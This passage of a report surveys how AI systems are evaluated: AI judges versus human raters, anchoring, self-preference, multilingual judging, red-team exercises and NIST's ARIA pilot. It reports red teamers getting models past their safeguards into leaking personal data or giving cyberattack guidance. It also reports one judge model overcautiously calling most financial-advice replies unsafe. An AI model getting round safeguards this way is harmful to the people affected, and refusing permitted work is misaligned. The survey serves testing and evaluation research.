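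In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested routing at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini models. Each sentence had to be judged factually accurate or not, and careful raters had already supplied reference labels. The AI judge searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. Its confidence was the share of valid runs that reached the most common verdict.

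The AI judge was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and the combined votes of raters recruited online were right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the judge's confidence was 0.62 or less, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the raters. Giving those sentences to the raters raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Jain and colleagues chose the threshold using the same sentences, which inflates the result a little, although a range of other thresholds also raised accuracy.

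Routing missed more than half of the judge's roughly 236 errors. About 111 were among the 280 sentences that went to people, and the other 125 or so were in sentences that nobody checked. An evaluator can find such errors by also sending people a random sample of the confident cases. Here, the judge would have been wrong in about 8% of them.

A larger follow-up found no overall gain from combining human and AI judgments. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 3,957 items on which both people and models make mistakes, including deceptive answers and unsafe plans by AI agents. Groups of three raters were right on 62.5% of the items and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet on 65.3%. Always picking whichever of the two was right would have raised accuracy to 78.0%. But across 260 set-ups, even the best rule for choosing between them in each set-up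 was on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than the better of the two alone.

The most likely reason is that the models' confidence was not informative enough. Sonnet would state higher confidence in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one about 73% of the time, and Gemini about 68%, where chance is 50%. Shi and colleagues also set their thresholds on a mixture of very different tasks, while DeepMind's judge did only one. Routing seems worth trying on a single, familiar task, as long as the evaluator checks on fresh items that low-confidence answers are wrong more often.

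### AI critics and anchoring

An AI critic can also list possible faults in an output before a person rates it. The person checks the list, adds any faults the critic missed and gives the final rating. The usual failure is anchoring, in which raters start to defer to the critic's suggestions and stop catching its mistakes.

In an early test at OpenAI, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), researchers trained a critic called CriticGPT from a GPT-4 model. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and recorded them, so each program had at least one known bug. The critic caught many more of these bugs than human reviewers, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each program.

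McAleese and colleagues also gave reviewers the critic's comments to keep, edit or delete. On programs with bugs that people had found earlier, these reviewers wrote more thorough reviews than people working alone. Their reviews were no more thorough than those the critic wrote by itself, but they contained fewer invented bugs and petty complaints.

The critic also examined answers that a contractor had rated flawless, most of them not about code. Where it reported a problem, a person who saw its criticism substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without any criticism, the figure was 6%. The critic probably found some real faults, but the 24% figure covers only the answers it flagged, and its criticism may have persuaded some raters to give lower scores. Without reference labels for these answers, the comparison cannot show how much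 of the difference came from better judgement.

The DeepMind experiments did have reference labels. Jain and colleagues compared unassisted raters with nine groups who saw different parts of the AI's work, such as its search results, quotations from web pages, reasoning, verdict or confidence. The table shows how often individual raters were right on the 280 difficult sentences when they had no help and when they saw only search results and quotations.

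| | No help | Search results and quotations |
|---|---|---|
| All sentences | 69.3% | 73.3% |
| AI's verdict was right | 71.3% | 79.3% |
| AI's verdict was wrong | 61.5% | 64.0% |

The small gain when the AI was wrong could be due to chance, but the quotations did no detectable harm. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did even better when the AI was right, reaching 86%, but significantly worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong. On average, they did not improve significantly.

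Routing to raters who saw the quotations brought accuracy on the full set to 91.3%, compared with 89.3% for routing to unassisted raters. Practice may explain some of this difference, because the assisted ratings came later and people from the earlier experiments could take part again. In a still later round, the individual accuracy of unassisted raters had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. In that round, the quotations gave no detectable benefit, and the full display with verdict and confidence made raters less accurate.

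Shi and colleagues saw anchoring with newer models too. In one set-up, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers in random order, each with a reason, and raters could not see which one it ranked highest. On items that Sonnet got wrong, groups of raters without help were right 36.7% of the time, but groups with help were right only 20.6% of the time. Overall accuracy changed little, from 62.5% to 61.7%, because raters with help did better on items that Sonnet got right. Looking only at overall accuracy would therefore miss the loss of nearly half the useful corrections. The study did not assign raters to conditions at random, so the help may not have caused all of the drop.

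The best-supported remedy for anchoring is to show raters evidence and hide the AI's verdict, which worked for the less practised raters in the DeepMind study. Shi and colleagues found that shuffling the answers and hiding their ranking was not enough. They suggest having raters commit to their own judgement before seeing any advice, and Jain and colleagues cite research by Buçinca and others in which this kind of interruption reduced over-reliance. Neither Shi's team nor Jain's tested it on the rating tasks described here. Evaluators can measure anchoring by including items they know the AI got wrong and counting how often raters still correct it.

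### Experts write the rules and the AI applies them

People can also do most of their work before the judge starts. Bousetouane (2026) calls this "human-on-the-bridge" in *ProofAgent Harness*. An expert describes the field, the goals of the test, the measures that matter and the scoring rules. Software then puts the AI agent through conversations designed to make it fail, and several AI "jurors" score the transcript. If they disagree, they may vote again. The final report ties each judgement to particular turns in the conversation.

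A hospital specialist could write the rules for patient summaries once, and an AI judge could then use them to test every new version of the software without the specialist's further help. HealthBench's physician-written criteria could be used in the same way. The main risk is that the rules leave something out, because the judge would then handle the omission in its own way and no expert would be there to notice.

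In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six AI judges answer yes-or-no questions about replies to some 350 requests, including whether each reply was safe. The judges were fairly consistent about requests involving violence and other obvious harm. For automated decisions and for advice in regulated fields such as finance, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 called most replies unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice. The other judges were far more permissive in these categories.

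This disagreement is about the standard, because the instructions did not specify whether an AI may give financial advice. More votes would not resolve it, and a jury made up of the more permissive models would have reached a consensus with no basis in the instructions. An expert has to settle the question in the instructions. Evaluators can find such gaps by running several different judges on a small batch of outputs and showing the expert those on which the judges disagree.

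### Self-preference

An AI judge may also favour outputs from its own model or related ones. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) offers evidence from professional work. Experts from 44 occupations compared AI models' work with that of human professionals, without being told which was which. Comparisons took more than an hour on average, so OpenAI also built an automated grader from GPT-5.

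A win for the AI's work scored 1, a tie 0.5 and a loss 0. Agreement between two graders was 1 minus the difference between their scores, so a tie and a win counted as half agreement. On average, the automated grader agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, and experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. If chance agreement is about 50%, this five-point gap means that the automated grader's agreement with experts beyond chance was only about three-quarters of the experts' agreement with each other beyond chance.

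The automated grader agreed with experts less often on work by strong OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to earlier evidence that models favour their own answers. Experts also agreed less with each other about the work of stronger models, but on models from other companies the grader agreed with experts nearly as often as they agreed with each other. The results are consistent with self-preference but do not prove it, because lower agreement does not show whether the grader was too generous or too harsh. OpenAI still recommends expert comparisons, and it marked 12 of the 220 published tasks as unsuitable for the grader, some because checking them required internet access.

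The usual remedy is to use a judge from a different model family. The organisers of the multilingual exercise described below did this, but they did not run a same-family judge for comparison, so their results cannot show how much it helped. Omar and colleagues' test can show whether a particular judge compares well with human raters, but a judge that passes on one company's outputs may not pass on another's.

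Calibrating the judge separately for each system is a more direct remedy. Suppose a judge overrates its own company's model by six points and scores a rival correctly. If a single labelled sample contained equal numbers of outputs from both, the prediction-powered estimate would lower each system's score by three points, and the six-point advantage would remain. A separate labelled sample for each system would remove that advantage, apart from sampling error, but would require more human labels.

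### AI judges in ten languages

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise in which government bodies compared AI judges with human raters. Singapore's AI Safety Institute led the work with partners from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. They tested two older open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including English, French, Telugu and Kiswahili. The partners translated more than 6,000 prompts about crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to get around a model's safeguards.

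A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. People working for the partner institutes then made the same two judgements and noted why when they disagreed with the model. Where the two differed, the reported safety result used the human label. Vij and colleagues concluded that the model judge was promising as a baseline but people were still needed, especially for subtle harms and answers that sent mixed signals. In Cantonese, Malay and several other languages, for example, the tested models sometimes opened with a warning and then gave partial instructions for doing harm.

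According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), the largest gaps between the AI judge and human experts were in Japanese and Telugu. Japanese has plenty of written material to train on, so the amount of text online in a language is a poor guide to whether a judge will work in it. Some of the disagreement was probably human error, since most languages had few annotators, and annotators sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again.

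How often AI judges agree with people also depends on the task. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), judges only had to decide whether a model had complied with a request for misinformation or refused it. They typically agreed with people more than 85% of the time, but notably less often in Igbo. Later joint testing covered AI agents, which take a series of actions and so give the judge much more to assess. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported that judges differed from human annotators in about 23% of cases for one model and 28% for another. In most languages the judges were more lenient than people because they missed nuances and inconsistencies.

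Vij and colleagues recommend trying several judges, wordings and prompt languages, and automatically flagging borderline cases for people to review. The comparison by Vishnubhotla and colleagues suggests caution about treating consistency across languages as evidence that a judge works. When translations of replies to finance-type requests were compared, the judge Command-A gave the same safety verdict 98.67% of the time. Agreement beyond chance was close to zero (0.09), however, because it called almost everything safe. Testing a judge on a labelled sample in each language is still the surest way to check it.

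### Shared blind spots

A second AI judge adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Shi and colleagues measured how far two judges' errors coincide, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means both fail on exactly the same items. Sonnet and Gemini scored 0.60, while people paired with either model scored 0.41. Someone who always knew which judge to believe would have been right 74.9% of the time with the two models, and 78.1% to 79.1% of the time with one model and a group of people. A human group is therefore the more promising second opinion, even when it is no more accurate than another model, though its advantage shrinks if the people see the model's answer first.

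Human labels cannot reveal errors that the raters share with the judge. If both mistake a confident, well-written answer for an accurate one, they will agree and the error will go undetected. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that shared bias limits any test based on human labels. One remedy is to plant known errors, as OpenAI's contractors did with code. For patient summaries, a specialist could change a dose or delete a follow-up date in some of them and record each change. The evaluator could then count how many errors the judge missed, how many the raters missed, and how many both missed.

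## Red teamers and ordinary users as testers

A specialist who plants a wrong dose in a patient summary knows which error the raters should find, but nobody has a list of all the ways a new application might fail on its own. Red teamers search for those failures deliberately, while field testers encounter them during ordinary tasks. Both produce logs of people talking to an AI system, which can look much the same but support different conclusions.

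### How a red-team exercise runs

A red-teaming exercise should start from a decision that its results will inform. For example, a hospital might plan to delay its patient-summary application if a clinician can get it to reveal details about someone else's patient. The AI Research Center's *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement* advises organisers to write that decision down in advance and name the person who will make it. Otherwise, a striking failure can lead to a report that nobody has to act on.

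The organisers then set the scope, which should specify the whole application, including its instructions, filters, data sources and tools. If testers attack a version without the hospital's filters, their successes are weak evidence about the version that clinicians will use. The scope also covers which connected systems the testers may touch, whether they may use real records, and what they must do if they come across some by accident.

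The right testers depend on which failures matter. A skilled generalist may find weaknesses in the interface but miss a subtle error about anticoagulants. Outside testers have less reason to be lenient, but they may depend on the developer for pay, access or permission to publish. Testers can also spend hours with disturbing material. The AI Research Center cites OpenAI's advice to get their informed consent, pay them fairly and offer them support.

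Good instructions define failure precisely and let testers choose their own methods. Scripting every prompt would limit them to finding problems the script's writer had already thought of. Software should record whole conversations, along with the system's version and settings, because a screenshot of one bad answer may leave out the earlier messages that led to it or the 30 retries in which nothing went wrong.

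When a tester claims to have caused a failure, reviewers check the claim against a rule written before the exercise, try to reproduce the failure, and group duplicate reports. Reviewers can disagree just as other raters do, so their agreement needs measuring too. The final report should describe what the team tested, what it left out, and what access it had, with any dangerous details in a restricted annex. Developers then try to fix the failure and turn it into a test they can rerun after each update. Blocking the exact prompt a tester used does not show that they have fixed the underlying weakness.

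### What a success rate estimates

The overall failure rate of an AI system depends on what people ask it:

failure rate = sum over kinds of request of (share of requests of that kind × chance that such a request causes a failure)

In ordinary use, the users determine the shares. In a red-team exercise the testers do, and they keep moving towards whatever has just worked. Suppose hostile requests succeed 40% of the time and other requests cause a failure 0.1% of the time. If hostile requests make up 0.1% of ordinary use and 95% of the exercise, the two rates are

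ordinary use: 0.001 × 40% + 0.999 × 0.1% ≈ 0.14%

red teaming: 0.95 × 40% + 0.05 × 0.1% ≈ 38%

The system is the same in both lines. An evaluator who knew what share of requests are hostile in ordinary use could in principle reweight the red-team results, but finding that share requires logs of real use, which outside researchers rarely get. Reweighting also assumes that a skilled tester's hostile request is no more likely to succeed than an ordinary user's.

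A red-team test in which every attack fails is just as easy to misread. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate for attempts of that kind could be as high as 1%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. At that rate, a second team making another 300 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A determined attacker needs only one success and may be more skilled than either team.

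Success rates are more useful for comparisons. If organisers randomly assign testers to two versions, hide which is which, and give everyone the same time and instructions, a difference in success rates is evidence that one version resists those testers better. The effort needed can also be informative, because a weakness that takes two messages to expose is more pressing than one that takes an expert all afternoon, even if both count as one success.

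### From DEF CON to Singapore

The first very large public exercise took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. According to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, 2,244 people tested language models from eight developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. They chose from 21 challenges, one of which was to get a model to claim a harmful qualification, such as being a licensed therapist.

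*Generative Red Team Challenge*, the organisers' slides, lists 17,469 conversations and 6,384 submissions, of which reviewers accepted 2,702. That is 42% of submissions, or about 15% of conversations if each accepted submission came from a different one. Neither figure is a definitive success rate, because the first leaves out conversations in which the tester gave up and the second includes those in which the tester was still learning how the platform worked. Review matters because most of the failures that testers claimed were not accepted.

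ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found* reports success rates of 76% for inducing faulty mathematics, 61% for false geography and 45% for false legal information. These rates are for chatbots from 2023, and they reflect the difficulty of each challenge as well as the weakness of the models. An event with more mathematics challenges would have had a higher overall success rate with the same models.

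Cohere and Google, whose models were among those tested, supplied some of the public report's authors. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* reproduces the authors' assurance that they did the analysis independently. Civil society, government and corporate partners also saw the report before it was published. This arrangement probably helped persuade the companies to participate, but readers have to take the analysis's independence partly on trust.

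The organisers changed the format in 2024. *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, explains that the second event concentrated on reporting flaws in a single model instead of collecting one-off failures from many chatbots. A winner described the event in CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*. Participants looked for flaws that the model card, the developer's public description of the model, had not disclosed. A submission needed hundreds of samples to reach the top tier. This format is closer to measurement because participants had to show a pattern and had a specific claim from the model card to test. The rules allowed only English, so participants could not report flaws in other languages.

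In November and December 2024, Singapore's media and technology regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), ran a multilingual red-teaming challenge for language models with the non-profit Humane Intelligence. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary* explains that no single organisation can test across all the languages and cultures in which people now use these models. Singapore AISI's *IMDA's AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) reports that more than 350 participants from nine countries looked for biased stereotypes in four models, in English and regional languages. According to Campaign Asia, 54 of them were experts in linguistics, sociology and cultural studies who tested in person, and more than 300 others took part online. The models included Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 and SEA-LION, which was built in Singapore.

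The best-known result is that 86.1% of the bias incidents took only one prompt. The share of single prompts that led to an incident could be much smaller. If testers had sent 100,000 single prompts and found 861 of 1,000 incidents that way, the figure would still be 86.1%, although fewer than 1% of those prompts had led to one. The participants were also looking for bias, so Campaign Asia's claim that bias surfaces easily in everyday use goes further than this result justifies. The result does show that safeguards against lengthy manipulation would have missed most of the incidents.

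For its second challenge, IMDA switched to testing whether applications leak data. *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) reports that more than 80 people from 14 Asian countries took part. The tests had to cover whole applications because a language model on its own has no customer files to leak.

Large public events often have a purpose besides measurement. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) discusses public participation as a way to make people aware of how these systems can fail and to prioritise communities' concerns. Short sessions, prizes and a wide choice of challenges can serve those aims well, but they make an event's success rate harder to interpret.

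### The unpublished exercise of October 2024

In October 2024, about 40 AI researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which draws on reporting by WIRED, the event was part of a NIST programme and Humane Intelligence helped run it. The targets were Meta's Llama, the AI modelling platform Anote, Synthesia's avatar generator and a security product from Robust Intelligence. The teams found 139 new ways to get around the systems' safeguards, including some that led the systems to disclose personal data or give guidance for cyberattacks.

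The organisers completed a report, but it was never published. People familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials withheld it to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that publishing such work had also been very difficult under President Biden. NIST and the Department of Commerce declined to comment, so the claim about the officials' motive rests on anonymous accounts. In July 2025, the new administration's AI action plan called for much the same kind of testing.

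Without the report, outsiders can do little with the number 139. The number of attempts is not public, so they cannot calculate a success rate. The count also depends on how finely the organisers distinguished one method from another, and it does not show how serious each failure was or whether each method still works. Company representatives attended and could learn from what the teams found, but other organisations that had built products on Llama could not. The teams also used NIST's own list of generative-AI risks and reportedly found some categories too vague to apply, a finding that would have been useful to others relying on the list.

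### People and automated attackers

Software can also carry out the attacks. Usually, one AI model writes prompts, the target replies, and an AI judge decides whether the attempt succeeded. This can cover far more combinations of topic, wording and language than a human team could, and a developer can repeat it overnight after every update.

Microsoft has used both manual and automated red teaming. By October 2024, its red team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products. The team built an open-source toolkit to automate part of the work. Its paper *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2024) concludes that automation helps to cover more of the possible risks but that people remain crucial. OpenAI started with mostly manual testing, including by outside experts who examined its image generator DALL·E 2 in early 2022. OpenAI's *Advancing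 red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes adding automated methods.

These accounts come from experienced teams describing their own practice, so they are weaker evidence than an experiment in which people and software attack the same system with the same budget. The models available to automated attackers have also improved greatly since 2024, so people probably have less of an advantage in writing ingenious prompts than they once did.

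Deciding what counts as harm still seems a good use of people's time. The linguists and sociologists in Singapore could recognise a stereotype that a general-purpose judge might miss. The judge's errors matter more in automated testing because real failures may be rare among so many attempts. Suppose software makes 10,000 attempts and 50 cause real failures. A judge that catches all 50 but wrongly flags 2% of the rest will report 249 failures, 80% of them false. People need to review at least a sample before anyone quotes such a count. People can sensibly decide what to look for and confirm what the software finds, while the software searches widely and reruns old attacks.

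An informative comparison would have a script, a red team and ordinary users test the same application, with the same annotators judging all the conversations. NIST's ARIA pilot did roughly that, although its automated part used a short list of fixed prompts and no AI attacker.

### NIST's ARIA pilot

*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot, ARIA 0.1, to which five organisations submitted seven applications, all text chatbots built on language models. Testers used the same interface for every application and did not know which one they were using.

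NIST used three harmless scenarios as stand-ins to avoid experimenting with real secrets or medical risks. In TV Spoilers, the chatbot had to discuss a series without giving away the plot, which represented protecting private or dangerous information. In Meal Planner, it had to respect the user's diet, allergies and preferences, which represented serving different kinds of people equally well. In Pathfinder, it had to give factual travel advice, which represented avoiding confident falsehoods.

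*The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* (Schwartz, Waters and colleagues, 2024) defines a guardrail violation as either releasing prohibited content or withholding permitted content. Under this definition, a chatbot can't pass simply by refusing to talk about television.

Each application went through three levels of testing. The first, which NIST calls model testing, used scripted prompts. The scripts NIST (2025) published are very short, with three prompts for television, five for travel, and eight for meals. All eight meal prompts are about making hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July under various restrictions.

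For the second level, 51 red teamers tried to break the guardrails between December 2024 and January 2025. Afterwards they reported how many attacks they tried, how many worked and how much effort the attacks took. NIST said this part of the pilot was not designed to mimic real-world use.

The third level was field testing, with 19 people. They began with a conversation on any topic, then asked about a series, a meal and a trip of their choice, and stopped when they felt they had what they needed. NIST's *ARIA Field Tester Orientation* told them to interact as they normally would. They then answered a questionnaire on whether the chatbot had been helpful and accurate, whether they trusted it, and whether they would cook the meal or take the trip.

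The pilot imitated ordinary use fairly well, but with some obvious gaps. In *The NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan*, Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues (2024) planned to recruit federal government volunteers, who may not be typical users. Testers did not have to take the recommended train. If a failure affects one user in 100, there is an 83% chance that it affects nobody in a group of 19. Unlike a controlled trial, the pilot did not compare people who had a chatbot with people who did not.

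The stand-in scenarios add another uncertainty, because a chatbot that withholds the ending of a TV season may still be poor at protecting a patient's address. Schwartz, Waters and colleagues recognised that NIST would have to establish the scenarios' validity as the programme went on. In *Real-World AI Evaluation Design and Planning*, Briggs, Westling and Skeadas instead set out red teaming and field testing for the settings in which organisations deploy their systems. This approach avoids the problem but makes it harder to give different systems the same task.

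### What calibration did to the labels

Seven annotators made 1,582 annotations on 508 dialogues. Most of these, 964, concerned whether a risk had materialised and whether the application had broken a guardrail. The others covered the usefulness of the answers (391), their style (100), their content (65) and the course of the conversation (62). The design called for several annotators to look at each dialogue without being told which level of testing it came from, although a red teamer's messages must often have revealed this.

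The annotators first recorded 185 "yes" and 445 "no" labels for whether the application had broken a guardrail. They could not decide in 111 cases, and they did not judge the remaining 223 because they had already answered "no" or "unable to determine" to an earlier question. After calibration there were 49 "yes" labels, 218 "no" labels and no undecided ones.

Calibration here meant that the annotators reconciled their own labels, unlike with an AI judge. Schwartz and colleagues planned for annotators to discuss difficult cases and settle discrepancies by consensus in a formal review. If the annotators could not agree, NIST would keep their separate answers rather than take a majority vote.

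After a consensus review, violations fell from 29% of the yes-or-no labels to 18%. There were 136 fewer violation labels than the original 185, but the missing labels were not necessarily all false alarms. If three annotators flag the same dialogue, they produce three "yes" labels, which the review can merge into one. The counts do not show how many labels the annotators merged, reversed or set aside. Merging alone could explain the whole fall in the percentage if dialogues with violations had received more labels than the others. A reader who saw only one of the two percentages would not know how much it depended on the review.

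### Working through the score tree

NIST combined the annotations and questionnaires in what it calls a measurement tree. The individual answers are at the bottom, each point above them summarises the points below it, and the overall score is at the top. All scores run from 0 to 10, and higher scores mean more risk. The pilot scored only one of NIST's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, "valid and reliable".

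Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, set out the rules for three of the applications. Within a level of testing, the tree averages the annotators' score and the testers' own score. It then takes the highest of the three levels as the overall score. For Application A, a travel planner built on a proprietary model, this gives

red teaming: (3.52 + 2.24) / 2 = 2.88

field testing: (3.06 + 1.67) / 2 ≈ 2.36

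overall: the highest of 0.72, 2.88 and 2.36 = 2.88

The 0.72 comes from the scripted prompts. That level has only an annotators' score, because no person was using the chatbot. The same arithmetic reproduces NIST's published scores for the other two applications, apart from rounding.

| Score (higher means more risk) | A: travel | B: TV spoilers | C: meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted prompts, annotators | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
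| Red teaming, annotators | 3.52 | 3.75 | 3.74 |
| Red teaming, testers | 2.24 | 3.34 | 3.05 |
| Red teaming, average | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing, annotators | 3.06 | 3.58 | 3.56 |
| Field testing, testers | 1.67 | 5.00 | 2.03 |
| Field testing, average | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

Application C's overall score of 6.30 comes entirely from the scripted prompts. The score would have been the same whether its red teamers and field testers were delighted or moderately annoyed. On basic functionality, annotators gave it 9.00 for the scripted conversations, 3.15 for red teaming and 1.88 for field testing.

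Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have missed problems that annotators noticed, that the application may handle automated prompts poorly, or that the prompts may not resemble real meal planning. The first explanation cannot account for much of the gap, because the annotators also read the field-testing conversations and gave them only 3.56. The other two remain possible, as does chance, since Greenberg and colleagues note that the high scores came from small samples.

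Schwartz and colleagues had a good reason to use the highest of the three levels' scores, which was to prevent strengths in one area from hiding weaknesses in another. Averaging the levels would have given Application C a lower score, 4.16. But the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high, and the level with the least data is often the noisiest. The scripted level also lacks the testers' scores, which were lower than the annotators' in five of the six cases where the pilot had both.

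Application B's overall score depends on the tree's use of the median (the middle value) to summarise the field testers' questionnaire. Application B scored 5.00, 1.67, 5.00, 5.00 and 0.00 on the five questions, which gives a median of 5.00 and a mean of 3.33. Using the mean would have lowered the field-testing score from 4.29 to about 3.46, and the overall score would then have been the red-teaming score of 3.55.

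The 0.00 is the score for whether the chatbot revealed spoilers, so the typical field tester noticed none. Annotators, who could check the responses against plot information, scored guardrail violations in the same level at 3.26. People asking about a series they have not seen have little basis for recognising a spoiler, and a patient reading a summary of her own colonoscopy may have a similar difficulty. The evaluation plan called this the gap between exposure and perception, and measuring it requires both testers' responses and annotators' scores.

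Some items seem to reveal little about any particular application. For superfluous information, the annotators' red-teaming score was 4.69 for all three chatbots, and the field-testing scores were 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42. These scores may reflect the method more than the chatbots, since the whole pilot had only 65 annotations of content, although the chatbots may have been equally long-winded despite doing different tasks.

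### Why the scores do not rank the applications

NIST warns that comparing the scores of 2.88, 4.29 and 6.30 is not meaningful, because each belongs to a different application doing a different task. Planning a meal around an allergy may be harder than planning a trip to Baltimore, or the hamburger prompts may be harsher than the travel prompts. Because each application in the table did only one task, and no two did the same one, nobody can separate the difficulty of the task from the quality of the application.

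The scores also lack margins of error, so even two applications with the same task could score differently by chance. Greenberg and colleagues therefore use the trees to describe each application and do not rank the applications. Under their mathematical definition, one tree is no riskier than another only if its score is equal or lower at every point, from the top to the individual answers. With more than 30 scores per application, this rule would probably leave most pairs unranked, which seems reasonable when one application is better at facts and the other at following instructions.

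In the pilot, NIST waited until after the testing to choose which questions counted towards "valid and reliable". In future it can choose them while designing the evaluation, which would leave less room for the results to influence the choice. NIST also plans to add measures of uncertainty and to try giving some answers more weight than others. In September 2026, NIST published a planning manual for organisations that want to run similar evaluations. To compare products, these organisations would need to give several applications the same task and recruit far more than 19 ordinary users.

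## Trials of people working with an AI system

All the field testers in NIST's pilot had a chatbot, so the pilot could not show whether they would have planned a better meal or trip without one. Testing this requires a trial with a comparison group. In the fullest design, some people do a set of tasks alone, others do the same tasks with the AI's help, and the AI also does them by itself. The organisers assign people to the two human groups at random, so that any difference in results is unlikely to come from one group being more skilled. They can also randomise by task, so that each person does some tasks with AI and some without.

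### Complementarity

A person and an AI show complementarity if they do better together than either does alone. Suppose doctors alone diagnose 70 of 100 cases correctly, an AI alone diagnoses 85, and doctors with the AI's help diagnose 80. The doctors get ten more cases right with help, but five fewer than if they had used the AI's answers unchanged. Researchers who never tested the AI by itself would see only the improvement and report a success.

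In most such trials the person sees the AI's answer and makes the final choice. The doctors in this example might have corrected 5 of the AI's 15 errors and replaced 10 of its 85 right answers with wrong ones. In general,

team accuracy = *a*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*)*r*

where *a* is the AI's accuracy, *s* is the share of its right answers that people spoil, and *r* is the share of its wrong answers that they put right. Here that gives 0.85 × (1 − 10/85) + 0.15 × 5/15 = 0.80.

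A person working with an AI is more accurate than the AI alone only if *r*/*s* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*), where *a* is the AI's accuracy, *r* is the probability that the person corrects a wrong answer, and *s* is the probability that they change a right answer to a wrong one. If the AI is right 85% of the time, *r* must be more than 5.7 times *s*. At 95% accuracy, it must be more than 19 times *s*. A doctor who improves a weak AI's results can therefore worsen a strong one's, even if the doctor's skill hasn't changed.

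### What the experiments found on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a slight correction for small samples. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers.

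| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| Results pooled | 370 | 1,955, of which 171 also tested the AI alone |
| Together, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Together, compared with the better of the two | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

In both analyses, AI helped people, but people and AI together usually did worse than the better of the two alone. The change from −0.23 to −0.35 is weak evidence that this shortfall has grown, because the intervals overlap. Fewer than one in ten of the newer results can be used to assess complementarity, because the other experiments never measured the AI by itself.

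In the 2024 analysis, people working with an AI did better than the stronger of the two alone when the people were stronger (+0.46), and worse when the AI was (−0.54). One team ran the same experiment on several tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and people with the AI 69%. At classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. Part of the pattern is probably arithmetic. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, and a person who only sometimes follows an adviser can more easily beat their own score than the adviser's much higher one.

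Combinations of people and AI did worse on decisions between fixed options (−0.27) and better on creating content such as text or images (+0.19, though this gain could be due to chance). Only three of the experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the job in advance. In the 2026 analysis, dividing the work was associated with better results compared with both people alone and the better of people or AI alone. Experiments that divide the work may also differ in other ways, so Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as an idea to test.

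The averages call for caution. The higher of two noisy scores tends to be a little too high, which makes complementarity look rarer than it is where people and AI are closely matched. The 2026 analysis included only peer-reviewed papers, so many of its models are probably older than the ones people use now, and its authors checked the AI agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage. The word "team" also covers different arrangements. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) sorted 53 papers into five types of team and doubted that lessons from one type carry over to another. A hospital would learn more from a trial of its own doctors using its own system than from either average.

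Doctors can gain little from access to an AI system that outperforms them. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases, half of them with access to a language model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

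### Medical advice for the public

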